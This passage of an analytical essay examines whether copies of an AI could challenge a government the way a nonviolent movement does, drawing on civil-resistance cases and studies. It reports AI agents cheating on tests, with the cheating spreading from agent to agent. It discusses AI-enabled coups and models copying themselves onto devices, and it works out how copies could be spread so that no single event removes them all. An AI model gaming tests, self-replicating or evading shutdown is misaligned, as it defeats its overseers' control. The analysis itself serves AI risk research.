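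Identical weights do not guarantee a common goal. Copies with the same desire can still conflict if each wants to finish its own task, and more copies would then mean more competition for the same computers and budgets. One copy may be negotiating for a landlord while another negotiates for the tenant. To act as one challenger, the copies would have to want the same outcome and care about it more than their assigned work. They would also need a way to distinguish a fellow conspirator's message from a developer's test.

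There is good evidence that copies of one model can influence each other's conduct, which is different from sharing a goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model, and varied what they could see of each other's work. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Among agents in teams, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

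The agents did not need a common purpose for this to happen, since each was working on its own version of the problem and could pass or fail whatever the others did. Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat both acted as permission and showed the agents a method that worked. The effect carried over to a second problem within the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 percent of the rest. But the gap shrank to 39 against 32 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and a movement would not last long if its members forgot its cause at every such handover.

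Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. All the live agents had the same weights and the same rule to follow, but some broke it and most didn't, depending largely on what their neighbors had done.

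This kind of contagion could help a challenger, since a trick that works for one copy may quickly spread to the rest. It would also reduce variety, because copies that imitate a neighbor's solution stop looking for their own. Objections can spread too. In one of Vaid's experiments, a cheater in the team led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82 percent of agents still cheating after reading one.

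All of these tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often copies would start breaking rules together in ordinary work. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. An AI that recruited other models to make its plans more varied would risk including one that reported them.

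## Why do personal ties to soldiers and officials matter, and can an AI have them?

Soldiers willing to shoot can clear a movement off the streets even if it has a million members and uses a dozen tactics. In an interview for Harvard Kennedy School's *Mightier Than the Sword*, Chenoweth said that large numbers matter because they can lead the people a regime relies on to shift their loyalty.

A crowd drawn from the whole society can make soldiers hesitate to fire. A soldier facing it sees people he knows, or thinks he does, and begins to doubt the order. Obeying might mean killing a neighbor, and he would have to live afterwards among people who knew what he had done. The soldiers beside him have relatives too, so he expects some of them to hesitate. If enough of them do, the regime may fall, and its successor may put anyone who fired on trial.

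What he expects of his colleagues matters because a regime can easily punish one soldier but not a whole brigade. Suppose that refusing is worth g to him, in a clear conscience and neighbors who will still talk to him, and that punishment would cost him c. If q is the chance that enough others refuse to make punishment impossible, he does better by refusing when

g > (1 − q) × c

Suppose a soldier is ordered to fire on a crowd, and the punishment for refusing alone would be ten times as bad for him as firing. He will refuse only if he is more than 90 percent sure that his colleagues will refuse too. If he recognizes his sister in the crowd, and firing becomes four times as bad for him, he needs to be only more than 60 percent sure. A crowd drawn from many parts of society makes firing worse for each soldier. It also makes him more confident that his colleagues will refuse, because he can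 see that they have the same reason to.

### Belgrade in October 2000

The Serbian youth movement Otpor planned its campaign against Slobodan Milosevic, the country's ruler, using lessons from earlier protests that had failed. In March 1991, for example, demonstrators fought back when police used tear gas and water cannons, and by the end of the day there were tanks in Belgrade. *Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic 2006) reports that these failures led Otpor to aim to bring at least a million people to the capital quickly and to make sure that the security forces would not obey an order to shoot. Marovic helped lead Otpor, so this is partly a participant's account.

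The army was easier to reach than the police. Serbia had conscription, so most soldiers were young men who kept in touch with friends and family and often shared their politics. The police were more closely tied to the regime, and Otpor got to know them mainly through arrests. Between May and September 2000, police detained more than 2,000 of its activists, about 300 of them at least five times. The government had called Otpor a terrorist organization, but the officers interrogating its activists met students, and about a tenth of the detainees were under 18. By the autumn, according to Binnendijk and Marovic, ordinary police officers knew more about Otpor's aims than most citizens did, and Otpor had learned a lot about the mood in the police. Getting to know the police this way would have been far harder if they had routinely tortured detainees.

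Milosevic falsified the results of the September 24 presidential election. In one of the strikes that followed, 7,000 miners stopped work at Kolubara, whose coal was essential to Serbia's electricity supply. When hundreds of police arrived on October 4 to break up the strike, the miners telephoned people in nearby towns, who came to defend them, and the police disobeyed their orders.

The next day about 800,000 people gathered in Belgrade. The regime had already fired police commanders who said openly that they would not act against protesters. Others were more careful, and told opposition leaders during the night that they would not carry out the orders they received. Zoran Djindjic, one of those leaders, later said the opposition had not fully believed them but had planned on that basis anyway. Chenoweth recounted in the April 2025 speech that when the order to fire came, the police pretended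 not to hear it. Activists with stolen police radios heard the order and saw that nobody was obeying.

When people later asked the police why, they gave ordinary reasons, according to Chenoweth's account to Harvard Kennedy School. One officer thought he had seen his own child in the crowd, and another thought he had seen a man who sold him cheap liquor on Saturdays. These stories are second-hand, and once Milosevic had lost power, officers had good reason to say they had been thinking of their neighbors and not their careers. Chenoweth thinks both motives mattered, because the police could already see that Milosevic was finished when they faced the crowd.

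Marovic watched the same day from inside the army, which had drafted him two weeks before the election. By evening all the officers in his unit had disappeared. The soldiers were debating whether to drop their weapons or bring them when they joined the protest.

Some of the protesters had weapons too. The United States Institute of Peace describes a force of 1,000 armed and disaffected police and soldiers that the mayor of Cacak led to Belgrade. A commander who held back may therefore have feared a battle as well as a massacre. Otpor had no idea what the Red Berets would do. They were a special unit of about 300 well-paid men, isolated from the population and implicated in war crimes. Otpor was counting on 300 men being unable to disperse a million people without shooting, and hoped that their commanders would see that most of the other forces would not help.

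### How much do defections matter?

Stephan and Chenoweth tried to measure this in their 2008 article. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in which security forces stopped carrying out orders, leaving out individual deserters and civil servants. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, defections more than quadrupled the chance of success relative to the chance of failure. Defections occurred in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones.

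In the article's regression on 267 campaigns, nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on defections. The percentages don't contradict this, because they describe only the campaigns that won. Suppose there are 100 campaigns of each kind, and defections occur in 30 of each. If 25 of the 30 nonviolent campaigns with defections win, and so do 25 of the other 70, then half of the nonviolent winners had defections. If 10 of the 30 violent campaigns with defections win, and so do 20 of the other 70, then only a third of the violent winners had defections. In this example, defections are equally common in both groups but help the nonviolent campaigns more.

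The article's other models support the same conclusion. In nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the likelihood of success relative to failure by about 46, though an estimate this large from only 94 campaigns is bound to be imprecise. In violent campaigns, the effect was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Lumping all kinds of disloyalty together may also have hidden an effect. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) separated them and found that nonviolent campaigns do make some kinds of large-scale loyalty shift more likely. Soldiers facing these campaigns are more likely to shirk, criticize the regime, speak up for the opposition or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common in violent campaigns. The Belgrade police were shirking, which was all the crowd needed from them, though shirking by soldiers is less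 useful to a guerrilla army.

As with crowd size, the 2008 data do not show whether the defection or the victory came first. Marovic's officers vanished on the day the regime fell, and an army that abandons a ruler who has already lost would still appear in the data as a defection. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials may switch sides when soldiers do not, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

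Officials have personal ties too, including to each other. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) gives the example of Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis who resigned after a federal immigration agent killed Renee Good there. Resigning is visible and may encourage others, but the official's replacement may be more obedient. The article, which sides with the administration's opponents, suggests that quiet conversations with colleagues beforehand may matter just as much. Those conversations depend on the colleagues trusting the official.

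### Fifty close contacts

A simple calculation shows how a crowd's size affects the chance that an officer knows someone in it. Suppose that a share p of the population takes part, chosen at random, and that the officer has 50 close contacts. The chance that at least one of them is in the crowd is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If 3.5 percent of the population takes part, an officer has about an 83 percent chance of having a close contact in the crowd. If 0.1 percent does, the chance is about 5 percent, or about 5 officers in a unit of 100. That difference affects q as well as g. An officer whose brother is in the small crowd can assume that most of his colleagues have nobody there, so if he refuses he will probably be alone.

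If the challenger then starts 300 million copies of an AI, the figure stays at 83 percent or 5 percent, because the copies are neither among the officer's 50 contacts nor in the square. They could raise it only by persuading more people to come.

The calculation doesn't show how many officers would refuse. An officer may fire even though his cousin is in the crowd, or hold back because he wrongly thinks he has seen a friend. The calculation also assumes that protesters are spread evenly through the population, which is often badly wrong.

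### When the soldiers come from somewhere else

Bahrain's 2011 uprising failed, making it an exception to the 3.5 percent rule. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, like most of the country's citizens. The royal family was Sunni and had recruited its security forces largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad, including Pakistan, Jordan and Syria. In February, these forces fired on protesters at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital. They cleared the roundabout for good in March, after Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more than a thousand troops and police.

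An officer's chance of knowing someone in the crowd depends heavily on which community the protesters are recruited from. Suppose the protesters in the example all come from one community, which makes up 70 percent of the country, and that 5 percent of its members protest. Turnout is still 3.5 percent of the whole country. An officer from that community with 45 of his 50 close contacts in it has a 90 percent chance of knowing someone in the crowd. An officer from outside it, with only one contact inside, has a 5 percent chance, which would rise only to 10 percent if turnout doubled.

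The Saudi and Emirati intervention makes it hard to say how far this explains the defeat in Bahrain, but the pattern appears elsewhere. Nennstiel's (2025) review of research on disobedience by soldiers and police, *Interacting with Security Forces*, treats forces foreign to the population as a distinct problem for unarmed resistance. Waging Nonviolence suggests that the US administration sent immigration agents to Minneapolis from distant states partly because police are less willing to arrest or shoot people in their own communities. However, an agency that needs many staff in one city would have to bring them from elsewhere anyway, so the agents' origin alone doesn't establish the motive.

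A movement can sometimes reduce its social distance from soldiers. The Indonesian soldiers in East Timor had few relatives among the people they were repressing. After the massacre in Dili, East Timorese activists sought allies among Indonesians, whom they now saw as fellow victims of the same dictatorship. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, the activists learned Indonesian, studied at Indonesian universities and held joint protests with Indonesian activists. This gave the movement friends in the soldiers' society.

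### How regimes keep their forces loyal

Rulers have also learned from cases like Serbia. In the April 2025 speech, Chenoweth described six methods that regimes now use to prevent defection. Trainers warn police and soldiers that protesters will try to put carnations in their gun barrels and are working for a foreign enemy. Rulers pay off their inner circle in advance. They split their forces into separate organizations, so that if one defects, the others may not. They use men in plain clothes, who are hard to link to an official force, for some of the violence. They purge officers they suspect of disloyalty, and they jail or even execute some who show it.

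The warnings about carnations make refusal seem like treason, which lowers g, and executions raise c. Purges lower q, because officers who are afraid to voice their doubts can't find out who shares them. But purges also leave the ruler less informed. After Milosevic fired the commanders who spoke openly, the remaining doubters made their promises to the opposition in private.

Splitting the security forces may not work as intended. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that these forces were more likely to defect where rulers had used a wide range of methods to protect themselves from coups. Peace Science Digest, which summarizes academic work, reports a later finding that defection is more common where forces are split to guard against a coup, and less common where they are split so that each can specialize. The precautions against coups may not cause the disloyalty, since rulers who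 already distrust their soldiers are the most likely to take them.

A division between forces can help protesters, as it did in Ukraine in 2004. A fraudulent election brought nearly a million people into Kiev. The Interior Ministry had brought in special forces from Crimea and eastern Ukraine, who lived in barracks with little outside news and had hardly any contact with the opposition. But a retired air force general, Volodymyr Antonets, had spent almost two years building a network of former officers who quietly sounded out old friends still serving in the army. Many mid-level officers agreed not to use force against protesters.

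On the night of November 28, an order went out to mobilize Interior Ministry troops and issue them live ammunition. The army's chief of staff telephoned the ministry and threatened to put unarmed soldiers between those troops and the crowd, and the crackdown did not happen. Western embassies and the domestic intelligence service also made calls that night, but a diplomat who took part told Binnendijk and Marovic that the army's call mattered more. Personal ties to the army had helped restrain the Interior Ministry troops, who had no such ties.

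### What could an AI offer a soldier?

Antonets's network took a long time to build because each conversation needed a person the officer already trusted. An AI could use separate copies to write to every officer in a country on the same evening, and each copy could be patient, well informed and quite persuasive. Movements have already used encrypted messages to reach lower-ranking soldiers and police. Nennstiel gives as examples Belarus in 2020, where the president stayed in power despite the protests, and Myanmar in 2021.

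Ukrainian organizers found that private conversations are not enough on their own. Volodymyr Filenko, who negotiated with the police for the opposition, said those contacts produced nothing until people were in the streets. An officer may fully agree with a message and still think his colleagues will obey orders. When a million people gather, he can see them, knows his colleagues can too, and can guess how the crowd is affecting their willingness to obey.

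An AI might get around this by collecting pledges. It could ask 1,000 officers whether they would refuse to fire if 700 others did, keep the answers secret, and announce the total only when it reached 700. If the officers believed it, this might raise q more than a crowd could. But a regime could send the same message to find out who was disloyal. In 2011 Sudan's government created a fake Facebook page for a protest, and about 17,000 people said they would attend. Chenoweth told Harvard Kennedy School that the government used the list to arrest people. An officer who remembered that would probably rather hear about the 700 from a relative than from an AI.

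Bribes could work better than personal ties in some cases. A large enough payment can raise g as much as having a sister in the crowd does, and an AI with money could pay many officers at once. But the regime can pay them too, and it can jail those who take the other side's money. An officer could also take the AI's payment and still obey his orders, whereas if he obeys them with his sister in the crowd, he has to live with what happens to her. If the bribes became public, they would also seem to confirm what his trainers had told him about foreign enemies.

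An AI could instead threaten to publish an officer's secrets or harm his family. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violent movements win fewer people over from the regime, partly because soldiers who feel threatened stick together. Taras Stetskiv, another negotiator for the Ukrainian opposition, did warn police officers that the regime was going to lose and that they would answer for any crimes they committed. The crowd made this threat believable, and it was milder than blackmail because an officer could avoid the penalty by obeying the law.

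An AI that a soldier already talks to every day might come closest to kinship. If he had confided in it for years about his marriage and his debts, and asked it the night before a protest whether he should obey an order to shoot, its answer could affect him more than a leaflet would. If the whole unit used the same AI, they might all get the same advice, and each could guess what the others had heard. The copies' similarity would then be an advantage, because it would make the soldiers more confident in one another.

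The regime could ban an AI companion from its barracks or make the company change the advice it gives soldiers. A single update would change that advice for the whole army, whereas the regime would have to deal with the soldiers' mothers one at a time. The AI would also be asking a soldier to take a risk that it doesn't share. If his sister is in the crowd, he could shoot her, and if he fires and misses, he will have to face her for the rest of his life. His rifle doesn't endanger an AI companion, and he can stop using the companion if it disapproves of him afterwards.

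### Forces without soldiers

All of this assumes that there is a soldier to win over. An automated weapon has no close contacts, so the 50 in the formula becomes zero, and so does the chance that one of them is in the crowd, however large the crowd is. A ruler with enough such weapons would have a force with no personal ties to the protesters, a more extreme version of what Bahrain's monarchy got by recruiting abroad.

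*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. If AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler would no longer need those people's support, and someone could build the systems to be loyal to a single leader.

In one Forethought scenario, a country buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so some of them will carry out an illegal order. Forethought also describes secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell its AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models,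 which would pass it on to later ones until a model with that allegiance controlled weapons. In a third route, a few people get exclusive use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or hacking, and perhaps take over military robots that others have deployed.

Coup leaders may not need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could stop other forces from intervening. Once in power, the new ruler could replace strikers with AI, and eventually even the people who helped with the coup.

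The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at the relevant tasks and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Neither existed when the report appeared in April 2025. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but a cheap robot is no use to a dictator until it can do a soldier's job. Until then, people will work alongside the machines, repairing them and choosing their targets.

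If 200 technicians kept an automated army running, and each had 50 close contacts, including relatives, about 166 of them would know somebody in a crowd of 3.5 percent of the population. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a ruler can choose and pay 200 people much more carefully than 20,000. Milosevic did this with the Red Berets. They were too few to disperse a crowd of 800,000 by hand, but 300 men directing thousands of armed drones would be enough.

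Automated soldiers could also be better than human ones at refusing illegal orders. A conscript may fire because he is frightened or because the man next to him did. If developers trained a robot army to put the law above any leader, and the training worked, it would refuse to shoot peaceful protesters even without personal ties to them. Its loyalty would be decided years before the protest, when the government bought the system and somebody wrote its rules. Protesters could not change that decision, so the public would have to scrutinize the purchase and the rules at the time.

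Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would create something like the division that helped in Ukraine, where one force could block another. Systems from different companies might still share a flaw, but an army running on one model could lose any chance of an internal split.

Another objection is that seizing a capital is easier than governing a country. Robots can clear protesters from a square, but that doesn't make anyone pay taxes honestly, report a fault at a power station or train new engineers. If people regard the new ruler as illegitimate, they can work slowly, hide what they know and damage whatever the robots aren't watching. Guarding every railway line and power cable against them would take an enormous force, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to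 accept a ruler.

The objection is strong as long as the ruler needs people to work. It weakens if AI also takes over the economy, the possibility *Gradual Disempowerment* considers. A ruler who wanted only mines, factories and data centers, and had machines to run them, might care very little whether the surrounding population cooperated. People could still sabotage those sites, but a ruler who didn't need their labor might respond by driving them away or killing them.

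An AI seeking power for itself could benefit from automation just as a human ruler could. Forethought considers a coup in which the leader's AI systems only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the systems could then take power from the leader. Such an AI would not need relatives in the police, because its own copies would already be doing police work. It would still have to govern, and people who had put up with a human dictator might be less willing to obey a machine that had overthrown him.

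## Are copies harder to suppress than a human movement?

Sometimes soldiers do obey the order to shoot, and the movement then has to survive the violence. A large movement can replace the people it loses, and the violence may backfire. Both happened in East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, but only after the independence movement had nearly lost a guerrilla war.

### Replacing losses

By 1980, Indonesian forces had killed most of East Timor's guerrilla commanders and destroyed about 80 percent of their bases, according to Stephan and Chenoweth. One surviving commander, Xanana Gusmão, crossed the island on foot to ask people whether they would continue the struggle. He later set up a nonpartisan resistance organization and dropped the movement's Marxism to win the support of the Catholic Church and Western governments. People who would never have fought in the mountains could now take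 part in the resistance.

Indonesia captured Gusmão in 1992, but the campaign carried on without him. Twenty-nine Indonesian and East Timorese demonstrators climbed into the US embassy compound in Jakarta during an international summit in 1994 and refused to leave for twelve days.

If police jail 500 people, a group of 1,000 loses half its members, while a movement of 100,000 loses 0.5 percent. But the larger movement still needs people who know what happened to those 500 and are willing to take their places. An organizer with ten years of contacts is much harder to replace than a marcher. A movement can also survive for years without winning. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, nonviolent campaigns that lasted longer were somewhat less likely to succeed fully.

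### The Dili massacre

In October 1991, an 18-year-old independence supporter, Sebastião Gomes, died during a clash at a church in Dili, the capital of East Timor. Indonesian officials said he had been stabbed, but the local bishop, Carlos Belo, had seen bullet holes in his body. The resistance had been planning a protest for a visit by Portuguese members of parliament. When the visit was called off, it held the protest on November 12 as part of a memorial procession for Gomes. According to WITNESS (2016), a group that promotes using video to document abuses, more than 1,000 people had attended the mass beforehand, and the crowd included students, farmers, mothers and children.

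According to Martin's *Justice Ignited*, troops at the Santa Cruz cemetery fired into the crowd for several minutes without warning and severely beat three Western journalists. A British filmmaker, Max Stahl, hid his tapes in the cemetery and returned for them later. The next day a Dutch reporter, Saskia Kouwenberg, smuggled them out of the country.

The Indonesian authorities cut the phone lines to the outside world. Officials said protesters had thrown grenades. They first put the number of dead at 19, then at 50, while a nongovernmental count found 271. After an official inquiry, the government removed two generals, and ten members of the security forces received sentences of eight to 18 months. The people the government accused of organizing the march, and a later protest in Jakarta, received prison sentences of between five years and life.

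Stahl's film made the official account very hard to believe abroad. American campaigners founded the East Timor Action Network and pressed their government to stop giving Indonesia military aid and training. The Indonesian government controlled the news at home, but one weekly magazine risked printing eyewitness reports, according to England's *Santa Cruz massacre woke up the world*. In 1996, Bishop Belo and the movement's chief diplomat, José Ramos-Horta, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

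East Timor voted on independence in 1999, almost eight years after the massacre. In between, an economic crisis hit Indonesia and a popular uprising forced out its ruler, Suharto. The massacre won the movement many allies, but independence would probably have taken much longer if Suharto had stayed in power.

### When does repression backfire?

Indonesian troops had carried out larger massacres in East Timor before the one in Dili. In 1981 they shot some 400 people, nearly everyone in a group of guerrillas who had surrendered with their wives and children. In August 1983 they killed more than 1,000 people, according to the provincial governor then, and no foreign government pressured Indonesia to stop. The number of deaths therefore can't explain why the Dili massacre had such a different effect.

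One difference was that outsiders believed the witnesses to the Dili massacre. People who escaped from East Timor had described earlier atrocities, but nobody abroad could check their accounts. Stahl reported that many Timorese were smiling the morning after the massacre, because foreigners had filmed it and soldiers had beaten foreigners too, so the world might finally take notice.

Another difference was that the victims were unarmed mourners. The 1983 killings followed a guerrilla attack that had killed more than a dozen Indonesian soldiers, and an Australian minister responded by saying that the guerrillas should stop provoking the army. When both sides are shooting, a government can describe a massacre as part of a war. Repression of an armed group can still backfire, though Stephan and Chenoweth argue that this happens less often. They note that cruel treatment by British forces in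 Northern Ireland brought the Provisional IRA more supporters.

A few East Timorese guerrillas kept their weapons until the end, but *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* notes that they attacked only military targets. After the 1999 vote, militias backed by Indonesia burned much of the country. Gusmão told the guerrillas to stay in their camps because he didn't want Indonesia to draw them into a civil war. The United Nations then authorized an Australian-led force to intervene.

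A regime can also try to prevent outrage. Martin identifies five ways to do this: covering up the attack, insulting the victims, giving a false account of events, holding an official inquiry that changes little, and intimidating people who might speak out. In 1983 a cover-up had been enough for Indonesia to prevent outrage. It tried all five methods after Dili, but the cover-up had already failed.

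### Repression in the statistics

Dili is a famous case partly because the repression backfired so badly. Stephan and Chenoweth looked for the same effect across many campaigns in a 2008 article. Among 234 campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent methods multiplied the likelihood of full success relative to failure by about 6.4, and that of limited success, such as partial autonomy, by almost 12.

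The article found no statistically significant effect of repression on the success of either nonviolent or violent campaigns, so it does not show that repression helps nonviolent movements. Nonviolent campaigns did better than violent ones under repression, but repressed nonviolent campaigns did not clearly do better than nonviolent campaigns that escaped it.

The article's test could easily have missed a real effect. Only about 33 of the 267 campaigns in its models had not faced violence, which leaves few for comparison. The data also record violence only as present or absent, so they can't distinguish a massacre like the one in Dili from a milder crackdown. Finally, the models control for defections by the security forces. If a massacre helps a movement by making soldiers change sides, that benefit will appear as an effect of the defections, not of the massacre.

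The data are also biased in the other direction, because they omit movements that police crushed too early to be counted. Including those would probably make repression look more effective. The figures give a movement reason to stay nonviolent under attack, but not to welcome an attack.

### Restoring copies from a file

Copies of an AI look much easier to replace than people. A movement needs someone brave enough to take a dead member's place, but replacing a copy takes only the AI's weights and a computer to run them on. The police can't frighten the next copy by torturing the last one, and the new copy has the same general skills as soon as it starts. However, it will lack whatever the last copy learned on the job, unless that copy saved notes somewhere safe. A copy that had spent a year getting to know the villages of East Timor, as Gusmão did, would therefore be harder to replace than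 one that had just started.

Size is a bigger obstacle for the most capable models. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, which would take up more than 5 terabytes at one byte each. Models of this size have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Moving even hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious, according to cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

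Small open-weight models are easier to move. Test results on how well AI models can copy themselves have changed quickly. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models and found that they posed no credible threat of self-copying, though they succeeded at many parts of the task and were improving fast. In May 2026, Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* described a Palisade Research study in which models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack other machines.

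That October, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

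The tests were easier than a real attack would be. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that they had also told the programs to spread and left the target machines without any login. His objection is fair for real devices, since the tests don't show that a small model could spread across defended machines. They also don't show whether a model would try to spread without being told to. But they do suggest that completing the steps will soon stop being the main obstacle.

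Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to spread slowly, doubling in number every few days. If they double every three days and defenders clean 40 percent of the infected devices in that time, the number of copies is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 every three days. If defenders clean 60 percent, the multiplier is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the copies gradually die out. Defenders therefore don't need to find every device at once, but they have to keep working until no copies are left, because a single surviving copy could start the process again, whereas a human movement with one member left is usually finished.

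The copies that are hardest to remove are also likely to be the least capable. A small model running slowly on TV boxes could be a serious nuisance, but it would be worse at strategy than the models in data centers. *Personality self-replicators* describes an AI agent that avoids this problem by relying on somebody else's large model. The agent itself consists of a few text files. The paper acknowledges that such an agent copies itself easily but depends more on outside resources. If thousands of these agents use one company's model, the company may be able to stop them all by cutting off their access.

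### One event that removes every copy

Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure, because one cause disables many parts at once. Suppose that an AI has n copies, and that the authorities find and delete each one with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a probability c of a single event that removes all of them. Then

probability of losing every copy = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

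With 20 copies and a 50 percent chance of losing each, the probability of losing them all is about one in a million if c is zero and 10 percent if c is 0.1. Doubling the number of copies to 40 would cut the first probability to about one in a trillion, but the second would stay at 10 percent, even with 300 million copies.

An AI would gain more by putting its copies in places that don't share dangers. If it split the 20 copies into two groups of 10, each with an independent 10 percent risk of a disaster that destroys the whole group, the probability of losing every copy would fall to about 1 percent. Copies that share a danger have a weakness similar to that of the twenty plans that all depended on the same bank clerks.

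Some dangers could affect many copies at once. Copies need chips, electricity and usually a network, and large models need a lot of all three in one place. A government can seize the chips, cut the power or order the owner to close an account. Copies on household devices don't need a data center, but they may all depend on the same security flaw, which a software update could fix if anyone still maintains those devices. An input that makes one copy malfunction may also work on others with the same weights, wherever they run.

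A government can also cut off many users by giving an order to one company. In 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to delete any copies, but a government could order a company to shut down a model in the same way.

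A single event can disrupt a whole human movement too, as martial law did to Solidarity in Poland, but the union survived. Its members still had homes, friends and jobs in the shipyards and mines. People can also keep going for a while without electricity or a phone, whereas a copy stops when its computer does.

The value of c also depends on how much the shutdown would harm the government. If a data center runs hospitals and the state payroll, officials may hesitate to switch it off even if they know hostile copies are running there.

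An AI could guard against nearly all of these events by storing its weights on a disconnected drive, where no power cut or network shutdown could destroy them. But the weights can't do anything until someone connects the drive to a suitable computer. Existing only in this form counts as survival under the formula, but it is a very limited kind for a political campaign, because the AI couldn't act as a challenger in the meantime.

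### Would deleting copies backfire?

A government that deleted copies of an AI would leave no bodies, and the only evidence might be a log file and the testimony of a few technicians. The AI could publish its own account, perhaps with a moving video, but people know that AI can make such videos of events that never happened. Officials could say they had removed malware or installed a security update, and many people would have no reason to doubt them.

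The closest thing to a test of the public's reaction is the retirement of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026).

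The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that users were planning street protests at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities, though plans don't show how many people came. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described others trying to build their own versions of the model. People can evidently become attached enough to an AI to organize on its behalf, and in 2025 their objections changed a large company's decision.

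But backfire depends on winning over people who were not already involved. After Dili, foreigners who had never thought much about East Timor joined campaigns for its independence. The #keep4o movement described itself as a coalition of AI users and developers, who had their own reasons to care about the product. According to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o on any given day. The day before the model's retirement, OpenAI still planned to go ahead.

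It is also unclear how much of the anger was about harm to the model. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that paying customers should be able to choose which model they use, which is a complaint about losing a service. Another, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), came closer to treating the model as a victim. It asked OpenAI not to delete the model, described the bonds between users and models as morally relevant, and noted that Anthropic had promised in late 2025 to preserve its models' weights and interview models before retiring them.

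GPT-4o is a weak test of repression for other reasons too. OpenAI had not deleted the model, since software developers could still use it. No government was involved, and the model had not challenged anyone. People might react much more strongly if a dictator deleted an AI that had exposed a massacre. If the AI had tried to take power itself, many of them would be relieved to see it deleted.

Being easy to replace could also cost copies public sympathy. The deaths in Dili caused outrage partly because nobody could bring the victims back. If an AI can start a new copy a minute after losing one, the loss looks much less serious. A government could also promise to archive the weights and say it had killed nothing. The AI could reply that each copy is a separate individual with its own memories, but it would have to persuade people that this was true and that it mattered.

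A family that finds an AI has copied itself onto their television without permission will probably see it as an intruder and want it gone. Copies that break into computers to survive give the government the same excuse for repression that guerrilla attacks gave Indonesia, even if the copies never hurt anyone.

A crackdown on an AI could still backfire if it hurt people. Patients might suffer if the government switched off a data center their hospital relied on, or police might injure protesters trying to keep the center open. The public could then turn against the government even if it didn't care about the copies, but it could also blame the AI for using patients and protesters as a shield.

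## Could an AI recruit the people it cannot replace?

An AI's human followers could walk out of their jobs, plead with relatives in the army and speak as citizens. To recruit them, the AI would have to get people to hear its message, agree with it, act on it, and keep acting when that becomes dangerous. Copies of the AI would be most useful in the early steps, which consist mainly of conversation.

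### Changing people's minds

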